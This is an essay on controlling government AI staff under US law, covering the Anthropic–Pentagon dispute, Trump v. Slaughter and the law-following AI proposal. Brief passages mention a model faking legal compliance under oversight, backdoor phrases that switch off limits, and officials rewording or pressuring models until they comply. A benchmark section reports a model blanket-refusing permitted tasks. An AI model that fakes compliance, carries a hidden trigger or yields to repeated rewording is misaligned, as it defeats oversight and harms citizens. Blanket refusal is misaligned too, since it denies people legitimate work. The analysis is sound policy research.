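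The American government has begun to set requirements for the models it buys. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for removing the system. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the requirements into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors about how their models work.

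There is a good case for such an order. Nobody should have to deal with a benefits agency whose AI staff favor one party, and voters have no other way to stop a developer from building in its own politics. The order also lets vendors show compliance partly by disclosing their instructions and test results, which could help outside overseers. But the executive branch both gives AI staff their orders and decides whether a model is neutral. If AI staff refused to single out opposition regions, an administration could call the refusal partisan and threaten to cancel the contract. The order's text covers the content of answers and doesn't extend to such refusals. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic concerned uses of a model that its developer would not allow.

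### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, gives the fullest account of what followed.

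In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

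The department's reasons went beyond the contract. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and the model itself. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

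The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California granted the company a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in its favor while the case continued. On August 27, that court set aside the designation under the first law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the court found "unlawful retaliation".

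The second law, from 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use. On September 25, that court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition depends on what the company does, not on its motive. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public views on AI regulation. The majority concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to block functions the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

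The majority's reasoning could reach far beyond these two prohibitions. When Anthropic denied having a kill switch, the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. A developer that openly trained its model to refuse abusive orders would also be shaping it to withhold a function, and might be excluded too if an official considered that function lawful and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covers only deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

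The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 21, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

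### A limit that no voter chose

Anthropic's supporters can point out that officials have sometimes refused to carry out abuses like mass surveillance of citizens. If AI staff replace those officials, the developer may be the only one outside the government who can refuse before the abuse begins. A president can't dismiss a company's executives, and the company can apply the same limit to presidents of both parties. The company may also know better than the government where its model is unreliable, which matters a great deal for autonomous weapons.

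The department also has a serious argument. Unlike Amodei, Hegseth answers to an elected president. Congress and the courts decide what the law allows, and nobody gave suppliers the power to veto lawful uses. A company that can block surveillance can also block policies that voters want. Suppose Congress lawfully tightened the rules for disability payments, and the developer of the benefits model disapproved and trained the next version to keep applying the old rules. That would be drift, and neither the president nor Congress could correct it directly, because its cause would lie outside the government.

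The government could switch suppliers, but that takes time. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. About a week after that period would have ended, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to finishing the move for classified work. During such a change, a benefits agency with no human examiners left would have to keep using the disputed model or stop paying claims.

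A limit that the developer publishes is easier to reconcile with democratic control than an unpublished one, even when both forbid the same thing, because voters can argue about it and their representatives can override it. Anthropic's two prohibitions were written terms, so the department knew about them, objected, and could look elsewhere. The public also learned what the department wanted and what the company had refused. A refusal trained into a model is harder to see, because it may appear only when someone gives the order, and the developer can change it with the next update.

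Company limits are also weaker than the dispute might suggest, because the government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies make good enough models, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of insisting on a ban on mass surveillance, the chance that all five insist is 33 percent (0.8⁵). Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If that threat lowered each company's chance of insisting to 50 percent, the chance that all five would insist would be 3 percent.

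O'Keefe thinks Congress should settle many of these questions itself, including what "any lawful use" permits and who decides. Legislators answer to voters, and they could require government AI to refuse certain orders no matter which company built it. But he doubts they could foresee every choice that goes into such a system.

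## What does US constitutional law now allow?

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court tightened a constitutional limit on Congress by ruling that presidents may dismiss the commissioners of a major regulatory agency for any reason. The case did not involve AI, but the justices' reasoning bears on whether Congress could stop a president from taking direct control of an agency's AI staff.

Article II of the Constitution opens by vesting "the executive Power" in a president. Supporters of unitary executive theory argue that because it names one person, everyone who carries out federal law is using the president's power and must be under the president's control. Opponents respond that having a single president does not settle how far Congress may protect lower officials from removal, since Congress creates their offices and the Constitution mentions no way of removing them except impeachment.

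### From Myers to Slaughter

In 1876 Congress required presidents to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson later dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it, and Myers sued for his pay. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents can't execute the laws alone, so they must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible.

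Nine years later the Court changed direction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these. The justices unanimously upheld the law because they saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many more commissions with similar protection.

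The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how later justices narrowed that decision. In 2020 they struck down the same protection for an agency with a single head. If one person ran the invented benefits agency, the president could probably have dismissed them even before 2026.

In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

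### The chain of dependence

Chief Justice John Roberts argued in the majority opinion that the framers had seen state governors share power with councils and chose a single president instead, partly for Hamilton's reason that a group can hide who is to blame. The framers knew the president would need assistants. But Roberts reasoned that assistants who could use the president's power against the president's wishes would in effect be another council, so the president must be free to dismiss them.

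Roberts took his main image from James Madison, who told the House of Representatives in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run through the government, with officials of every rank depending on the president and the president on the community. A commissioner whom the president can't fire breaks the chain, because voters who dislike what the commission does can't change it through the president. Roberts wrote that the people should know whom to blame, "and whom to fire", when officials use power badly.

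He also denied that protected agencies are free from political influence, arguing that if the president can't influence an agency, Congress will probably influence it more. He cited Kagan's *Presidential Administration* for this point, although she joined the dissent. Her vote is consistent with that article, in which she accepted that Congress may shield some agencies.

The chain depends on voters noticing what agencies do, and the research Bednar reviewed suggests they rarely notice. Such evidence probably wouldn't have changed the result, because Roberts treated accountability as part of the Constitution's design. For him the question was what the founders had chosen, not whether their choice works well in a modern bureaucracy.

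Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent disputed the majority's historical argument. In 1789 the House changed a bill so that it assumed the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. Sotomayor thought this showed only that presidents have the removal power when Congress says nothing. Roberts replied that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress can't limit it any more than it can limit pardons. Sotomayor also quoted Hamilton, who wrote in *The Federalist 77* that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace".

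Sotomayor relied even more on practice. Congress created its first modern independent commission in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted such bodies since. She agreed that it matters whether officials answer to the president, but said that impartial and stable government matters too. She argued that Congress and the president are better placed than judges to balance these aims. She admitted that neither she nor the majority could be certain how the change would turn out.

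### Gorsuch on the powers that remain

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the powers that presidents would now control. Congress has let commissions make rules and decide cases, often with little guidance. The FTC, for example, may define "unfair or deceptive" practices. Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control it.

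He pointed out that presidents can now combine these powers. A business that the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face a new FTC rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for an offense that the securities regulator had just created. Until now, coordinating such a campaign would have taken a lot of staff time at several agencies, but AI staff could make it much easier.

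Gorsuch also described a "ratchet effect". If every member votes, Congress can give away a power with 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, but taking it back over a president's veto requires 290 and 67. He therefore wanted judges to enforce the rule that only Congress may make laws, and to require clear permission from Congress before an agency claims an extraordinary power. No other justice joined his opinion, so it is not binding law.

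His argument still matters for how Congress writes statutes. If a law says only that a benefits agency must pay people who "cannot work", whoever writes the AI staff's instructions has nearly complete control over who qualifies. That person has much less control if the law lists the medical evidence that proves a claim.

### What Cook decided about the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices ruled on Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump cited an allegation that Cook had committed mortgage fraud before she took office.

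Summaries of *Trump v. Cook* differ on how much the case settled. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the government hadn't let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the justices also held that the governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional.

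The Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) supports both descriptions. The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet that requirement. But the majority also spent several paragraphs rejecting Justice Clarence Thomas's argument, in dissent, that the protection was itself unconstitutional. A footnote describes the majority as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured".

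The government had not challenged the protection, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that its validity was outside the case. A future president might use her objection to argue that the passage isn't binding. The majority did not decide whether Trump had a good enough reason to dismiss Cook, and said he could try again after giving her proper notice.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that presidents did not control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Congress would struggle to use this exception for an independent board that ran the government's AI. No such board existed in 1791, and the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give even the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

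### Who else might lose protection?

*Slaughter* did not decide whether presidents may dismiss "inferior officers", who work under an agency head. Older rulings, including one from 1886, let Congress protect some of them from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the legal basis for protecting ordinary civil servants comes largely from those nineteenth-century cases. Sotomayor warned that the majority's logic could also reach the "lowest officers", because Madison's chain of dependence extends to them.

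The majority also left open whether its ruling applies to judges on specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Judges on these "non-Article III" courts lack the lifetime tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives regular federal judges. The answer could matter a great deal for benefits. In 1958 the justices protected a member of the War Claims Commission from removal. The commission decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War, which resembles deciding disability claims. But the 1958 ruling relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, and Sotomayor doubted that such bodies could still depend on it.

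The administration has tried to loosen the protection of some career officials by regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes a February 2026 rule from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service. The rule creates a category for career jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and gives people in those jobs different notice and appeal rights. Trump first tried this in 2020 under the name "Schedule F", and Joe Biden revoked it the next year.

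The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' interests, estimates that the rule affects about 50,000 employees, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. Agencies could dismiss them quickly for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026), the rule's stated purpose is to address "policy resistance".

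Before anyone is reclassified under the rule, agencies must propose which jobs to reclassify, OPM must review the proposals, and the president must issue a separate order. Political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers remain forbidden, but OPM (2026) says the employing agencies will enforce those bans instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog. An official who objects to an order may therefore have to seek protection from the agency that gave it.

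Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reported that a coalition was likely to sue and that a bill in Congress would permanently secure the old protections. A later president could also repeal the rule, but only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can undo *Slaughter*.

The share is only two percent today because most federal employees don't make policy. In the invented benefits agency, the few dozen people left set the AI staff's instructions, so many of their jobs could plausibly count as policymaking. Automation could thus let the president dismiss almost all of an agency's human employees at will.

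### What Congress can still do

Congress creates agencies, so it can take powers away from them, abolish them, or split their work among several bodies. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and that Congress can require Senate confirmation for more lower-level posts. Congress can also prescribe procedures, as it does in the Administrative Procedure Act. It could bar a commission from acting without a quorum, or require a supermajority so that at least one member from the other party must agree.

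The wording of a supermajority rule matters more now that presidents can dismiss commissioners. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and the law requires four votes to change the AI staff's instructions. If the president fires both opposition members, the three who remain can't change the instructions until the Senate confirms a new member. But if the law requires two thirds of the sitting members, two of those three votes are enough, so the president's party can change the instructions alone.

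A deadlock could be harmful in an AI-run agency because the AI staff could go on deciding claims under the old instructions while nobody had authority to change those instructions. If a faulty update had just caused the staff to refuse honest applicants, a supermajority rule meant to prevent abuse would keep the error in place. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency restore an earlier version of the instructions without a supermajority.

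Congress also controls money, which Gorsuch called its most notable remaining tool. A president can veto a bill that takes away a power, but can't spend money Congress hasn't appropriated. Either house can therefore refuse to fund an AI system without a two-thirds vote. Cutting off funding for a benefits agency's AI staff could also stop the benefits, so it would do less damage to attach a condition to the money. For example, Congress could fund the system only if the agency kept a complete record of the system's instructions.

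### Does the power to fire officials include a power to configure AI?

For AI staff, the nearest equivalent to the president's removal power is the power to configure them by choosing the model, writing its instructions and approving its updates. The power to dismiss officials gives presidents control mainly because officials adjust their behavior to avoid being fired. An AI system has no office to be removed from and no salary or career to lose, so it will follow a president's wishes only if someone puts them into its instructions or training.

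The Supreme Court has not decided who holds that power. A president could argue from the description of executive power in Madison's speech as "appointing, overseeing, and controlling those who execute the laws". If AI staff execute the laws, a president who can't change their instructions doesn't control them. A statute that locked the president out might break the chain of dependence more completely than a protected commissioner did, because a president could at least try to persuade a commissioner.

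Congress could reply that an AI system is a way of doing the work, not a deputy. Statutes already specify whom agencies must pay and what evidence they must consider, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the justices have never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Writing such requirements into a model's instructions takes away nothing the president was entitled to. Roberts himself wrote that the president is not all-powerful, and cited the 1952 decision against Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

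Congress's argument is persuasive when a statute sets a rule for the AI staff, such as treating applicants equally wherever they live. It is much weaker when a statute lets someone other than the president choose the staff's instructions. A board of protected experts that made this choice would be exercising discretion over how the government carries out the law, as the FTC's commissioners did.

Congress can more easily make inspection independent of the president. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he contrasted investigating and informing with the power to sue. Congress could probably give protected inspectors the right to test an agency's AI and publish their findings, but not to change the AI or switch it off.

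| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May the president fire commissioners who enforce the law, as the FTC's do? | Yes | Settled by *Slaughter* |
| May one house of Congress overturn an agency's decision on its own? | No | Settled since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) |
| May Congress require AI staff to follow set rules and keep records? | Probably | Argument from Congress's power over procedure |
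| May Congress fund AI staff only on such conditions? | Probably | Argument from its power over spending |
| May officials whom the president can't fire choose the AI staff's instructions? | Probably not | Argument from *Slaughter* |
| May the president write the instructions when a statute gives that job to an agency head? | Unclear | Good arguments on both sides |

The last question may matter less than it seems, because a president who can fire the agency head may not need to write the instructions personally. In 1833 Andrew Jackson wanted to move the government's deposits out of the Second Bank of the United States, but the law left that decision to the Treasury secretary. Secretary William Duane refused, so Jackson fired him, and the next secretary, Roger Taney, carried out the plan.

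In an AI-run agency, a president would likewise need only one agency head willing to approve a new instruction, and no examiners with civil service protection would be left to resist it. *Slaughter* therefore gives a president more practical power over AI staff than over human staff, even though the ruling concerns only human officials.

Congress could require AI staff to refuse unlawful instructions, whoever approves them. O'Keefe's suggestion that legislators decide what government AI must refuse depends on Congress having this power. A president might object that someone has to interpret the law before a court rules, and that the Constitution gives this job to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

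Roberts treated those words as one reason presidents must control the people who carry out the law, while Sotomayor read them as a president's duty to obey the law. An AI system that refuses a plainly illegal order is compatible with both readings, since no president has a right to give such an order. The readings lead to different conclusions when the AI refuses an order that a court would have found lawful.

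## Can AI staff be made to obey both the leader and the law?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping one commander over an agency but limiting what that commander can order. The AI staff would serve the president loyally within the law and refuse to do anything unlawful. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey their principal and will break the law unless getting caught would hurt that principal.

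Human agents already work under a similar rule. They must normally follow instructions from the person they act for, but have no duty to follow unlawful ones. A law-following system would also refuse to use illegal means for a lawful purpose. If the president's office told the benefits agency to reduce fraud, the agency's AI staff could check applications against government records but could not hack into applicants' email accounts. They also could not refuse a harsh but lawful policy just because their developer disapproved of it. *Law-Following AI* prefers law to a developer's ethics as a source of limits because elected legislators write the law and courts can settle disputes about it.

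### Which laws count, and how certain must the system be?

The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for harm, rather than requiring obedience to every law. It leaves the full list open. In the invented benefits agency, the equal-treatment rule comes from the program's own statute, so a system that checked only the core laws might miss that an order for extra fraud checks in opposition regions conflicts with the rule.

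The Constitution may forbid that order too, because the president's office wants to punish people for how their regions voted. But the order doesn't give that reason, so the AI staff would have to infer it. The statutory rule is easier to apply because it covers what the agency does to applicants, whatever the motive. Legislators who want AI staff to reliably refuse such orders should therefore write rules about conduct.

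The proposal would let AI staff take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, since the law is often uncertain. It doesn't specify how likely an order must be to be unlawful before they should refuse it, but the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If carrying out an unlawful order does four times as much harm as refusing a lawful one, refusing is better whenever the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds 20 percent. At 20 percent, the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

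A system that can pause an order and ask someone should do so at much lower levels of doubt than it would need to refuse. If a short pause does a tenth as much harm as refusing a lawful order, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the order is unlawful is above about 2.4 percent (0.1 ÷ 4.1), provided the reviewer gets the answer right. An agency could then have the system pause doubtful orders and refuse only clearly unlawful ones.

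### How could Congress impose the requirement?

*Law-Following AI* would make the government prove that a system follows the law before using it in sensitive work, probably by showing that the system reaches a minimum score on a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. They feel most strongly about coercive work such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, so Congress might have to explicitly extend the requirement to decisions about benefits.

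Suing the government afterwards is a weak substitute for having AI staff that obey the law. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical prison warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Federal law lets the prisoner sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison, he might have nobody to sue, because that law applies only to persons and the state may be immune. More than 40 scholars discussed law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025, and few of them disputed that liability would deter a government's AI less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

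Congress could also declare an AI system's official actions void unless the system had passed the test. In a benefits agency, Congress would have to limit this rule to actions that harm claimants, such as refusals and delays. Otherwise people could lose payments they were entitled to because the agency had used a system that hadn't passed.

Even if a model meets a strict pass mark, an official may get it to obey an unlawful order by rewording the order repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders. If an official tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The agency should therefore record refusals and report repeated attempts to someone outside the office that gave the order.

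A model could also pass the test and break the law later. Hernandez Delgado warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that a model might fake legal compliance while someone is overseeing it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the legal limits.

### The regional order, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency's AI staff are law-following and Congress has put the equal-treatment rule on the list. They then receive the order for extra fraud checks, which names 12 regions.

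The system first works out that the order would make applicants in those regions wait longer for their payments than everyone else. It then searches the listed laws and finds the equal-treatment rule.

Next, the AI staff has to judge whether the order and the rule really conflict. The president's office could argue that equal treatment means checking equally risky claims equally, so regions with more fraud may get more checks. The AI staff can compare that argument with the agency's records. Suppose past audits found fraud in 1 percent of claims in the 12 regions, but in 2 percent in three regions the order leaves out. Then the records don't support the stated reason well, and the order is probably unlawful. If the 12 regions had the most fraud, the order might comply with the statute even though the motive behind it was bad.

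If the system concludes that the order is unlawful, the proposal requires only that it refuse, so it would keep paying claims under the old instructions. Whether it should also report the order is a separate design choice. In their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically alert Congress to abuses. Without a report, the president's office could quietly reword the order or replace the model.

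If the system is unsure, it could consult a human lawyer, as *Law-Following AI* expects in hard cases. It could not ask a judge for advice, because federal courts decide only actual disputes. An applicant would have to sue, and would have little reason to do so over an order that the AI staff hadn't carried out.

Whether the agency keeps paying in the meantime therefore matters a great deal. If it does and the order turns out to be lawful, the president has lost some time, but holding the payments gives the president's office what it wanted without having to win the legal argument.

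### Do current models obey the law when told to break it?

Models vary widely in how often they refuse abusive requests and requests that conflict with a legal rule. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six models to copy the front pages of popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 explicitly prohibited automated copying in their terms of service or in a file for automated programs. When the request mentioned no rules, five of the six models copied the forbidden pages almost every time.

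| Model | Given the rules and a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

*Share of the sites prohibiting copying on which each model complied with the prohibition.*

When told to ignore websites' rules, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always refused to copy from sites that prohibited it, but it also refused 98.5 percent of the time on sites that didn't. Imperial and colleagues read its replies and found blanket refusals, with no reasoning about what each site allowed. The model did much better when they pasted each site's rules into the request and gave no instruction about obeying them. It then followed the rules on 83.6 percent of the sites that prohibited copying and wrongly refused on only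 8.2 percent of the others. An agency should probably give its AI staff the relevant statute with each order instead of relying on them to look it up.

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, had 11 models choose pictures for commercial projects from a collection in which half were under copyright. When a hurried user told the models not to worry about licenses, the seven closed models chose copyrighted pictures less often than when nobody mentioned licenses, while the four open-weight models chose them more often. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate on a website task fell from 38.3 to 19.6 percent. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licenses, even a dismissive one, may make the closed models more careful. If so, a leader could more easily get such models to carry out an unlawful order by not mentioning the law. In about 45 percent of the violations the researchers examined,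 the model never opened the file that gave a picture's copyright status.

People were not reliably better than the models. When told not to worry about licenses, they chose copyrighted pictures in 46 to 50 percent of cases, more often than any of the closed models. But when told to respect copyright, they chose copyrighted pictures in at most 6.6 percent of cases on any task, while no model got below 9.6 percent.

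The experiment closest to an agency's situation set a boss's wishes against a regulation. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models recommend suppliers for a company. An environmental regulation favored certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. When the standing instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time.

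Compliance fell sharply in many cases when a manager let staff choose any supplier or the board told them to put cost first. Under the board's policy, five models complied no more than 4 percent of the time. The instructions in these tests described the regulation neutrally, without telling the models to obey it, so some may have treated it as optional. Mentioning a penalty could also reduce compliance. When Okamoto and colleagues added a small, unlikely fine to the firmly worded rule, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent, as if the model treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

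Telling the models to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, helped some much more than others. When employees pressured the models, the instruction raised average compliance with the law by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Urgency was the hardest pressure to resist. When an employee pleaded a deadline and the fine was small, Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the law every time with the added instruction, but no other model did so more than 45 percent of the time. An office might therefore get a model to run unlawful fraud checks by saying they had to be done before Friday's payments.

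In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model's explanation mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could find most of the violations by searching the explanations for it.

Breaking a website's terms or buying from the wrong supplier is very different from abusing state power, and models might break criminal laws less readily. These experiments mostly measure the effect of instructions, while the proposal also depends on training. Researchers also need to test longer tasks, because a leader could split an abuse into steps that each look harmless. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often AI agents break European Union law on ordinary requests, doesn't yet cover tasks with several dependent steps.

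### What would developers train a model to do?

To train a model to follow the law, a developer needs a settled idea of what following it means. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests training models on examples of legal reasoning and on the principles courts use to read statutes, then testing how the models interpret ambiguous rules. But judges disagree about those principles. Textualists go by the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while purposivists ask what the law was meant to achieve. The Cambridge workshop left open which approach an AI should follow.

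Suppose letters take a week longer to reach remote areas. If the benefits agency gives every applicant 30 days to send a missing document, it treats them equally in the most literal sense, but giving remote applicants 37 days may serve the purpose of the rule better. Human examiners in different offices would probably handle this differently until an appeal settled it. The AI staff would apply one answer to everyone from the first day, and the developer might have chosen that answer without realizing it.

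Strict obedience can also be a fault, as in Rozenshtein's example of visa enforcement. According to the workshop report, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules.

### Abuse that stays within the law

O'Keefe conceded in 2026 that the law will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that requiring AI to follow the law can't stop systems from exploiting them, because using a loophole is legal. He now wants Congress to approve individual systems as well, partly so that it can judge their character.

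His example is a system that combines government records, purchased data and camera footage to find crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A government could use it to investigate opponents and ignore allies. Prosecuting people for their politics is illegal, so law-following AI would be a safeguard if someone openly ordered it. It would help much less if the government gave priority to offenses that happened to be more common among its opponents, because the political motive would be very hard to prove. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court presumes judges may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. He expects AI to increase presidential power, and he thinks most of that increase would fit within existing constitutional law.

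This objection shows that the proposal is incomplete, but not that it is useless. A leader who has to stay within the law often has to give up more to commit the same abuse. To comply with a clear equal-treatment rule, the president's office might have to order the extra fraud checks everywhere, which would delay payments to its own supporters too.

### Who decides what the law is?

The hardest problem is that AI staff need someone to tell them what a disputed law means. If that person works for the president, the law may no longer limit what the president can order the AI staff to do.

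In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a different reading as the government's position, in a regulation or in court, without permission from one of them. The order doesn't mention AI, and it uses the civil service law's definition of an employee, which covers officers and other appointed individuals. It therefore probably doesn't bind AI staff directly, but it binds the officials who write their instructions.

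Suppose the attorney general issues an opinion that equal treatment permits extra checks in any region the president considers risky. Officials at the benefits agency would have to accept that reading. If they had told the AI staff to follow official legal opinions, every copy would carry out the regional order, and the agency could still describe its AI as law-following. A convenient new legal opinion helped keep Robodebt going in much the same way.

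There is a reasonable case for the executive order. Presidents have long had authority to settle legal questions within the executive branch, though they usually leave this to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Without a common reading of the law, two agencies might apply one statute in opposite ways, or an official might block a policy with a far-fetched legal objection. Under the order, officials must also apply it consistently with the law, and nothing in it permits them to ignore a court's judgment, so the danger is greatest before a court has ruled.

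| Whose reading the AI staff follow | What they do once the attorney general approves the regional order |
|---|---|
| The president's lawyers | Carry it out |
| The courts, once they have ruled | Carry it out until someone wins a case |
| The courts, by predicting the ruling | Refuse if they expect the government to lose |
| The text of the statute | Refuse if the words are clear enough |
| Their own legal judgment | Act as their training leads them to |

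*Law-Following AI* describes the appeal of having an AI system predict how courts would rule. The system would then defer to judges, whose authority to interpret the law most people accept. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so that the system doesn't treat an order as lawful because it expects someone to hide evidence, bribe a judge or issue a pardon. Many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, so there is little to predict for those rules.

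An AI system that predicts whether orders will survive in court also needs a margin of safety. Suppose the president's office issues ten doubtful orders, each with a 60 percent chance of surviving. A system that followed every order more likely than not to survive would carry out all ten, and on average four would be illegal.

Relying on the text of the law keeps power with the legislature, and *ScrapeBench* suggests that models can apply a written rule fairly well when given its text. But this approach works only where the wording is clear. A rule that the agency must treat applicants equally wherever they live is less open to dispute than one that requires "fair" treatment.

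AI staff that relied on their own judgment could resist a biased official opinion, but they might also reach legal conclusions that no court would accept. *Law-Following AI* warns that a system ready to act on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. The developer's choices in training would become a kind of unofficial law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help interpret and enforce the law while also being subject to it, and warns that this could make legal doctrine more centralized and brittle.

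It seems safest for AI staff to follow court judgments first, then a short list of clear statutory rules, and the president's lawyers on everything else. The attorney general would settle most questions, such as what counts as proof of disability when the statute is vague, but the attorney general's opinion could not override a listed rule. If the two appeared to conflict, the AI staff would pause any order based on that opinion and keep paying claims until a court decided.

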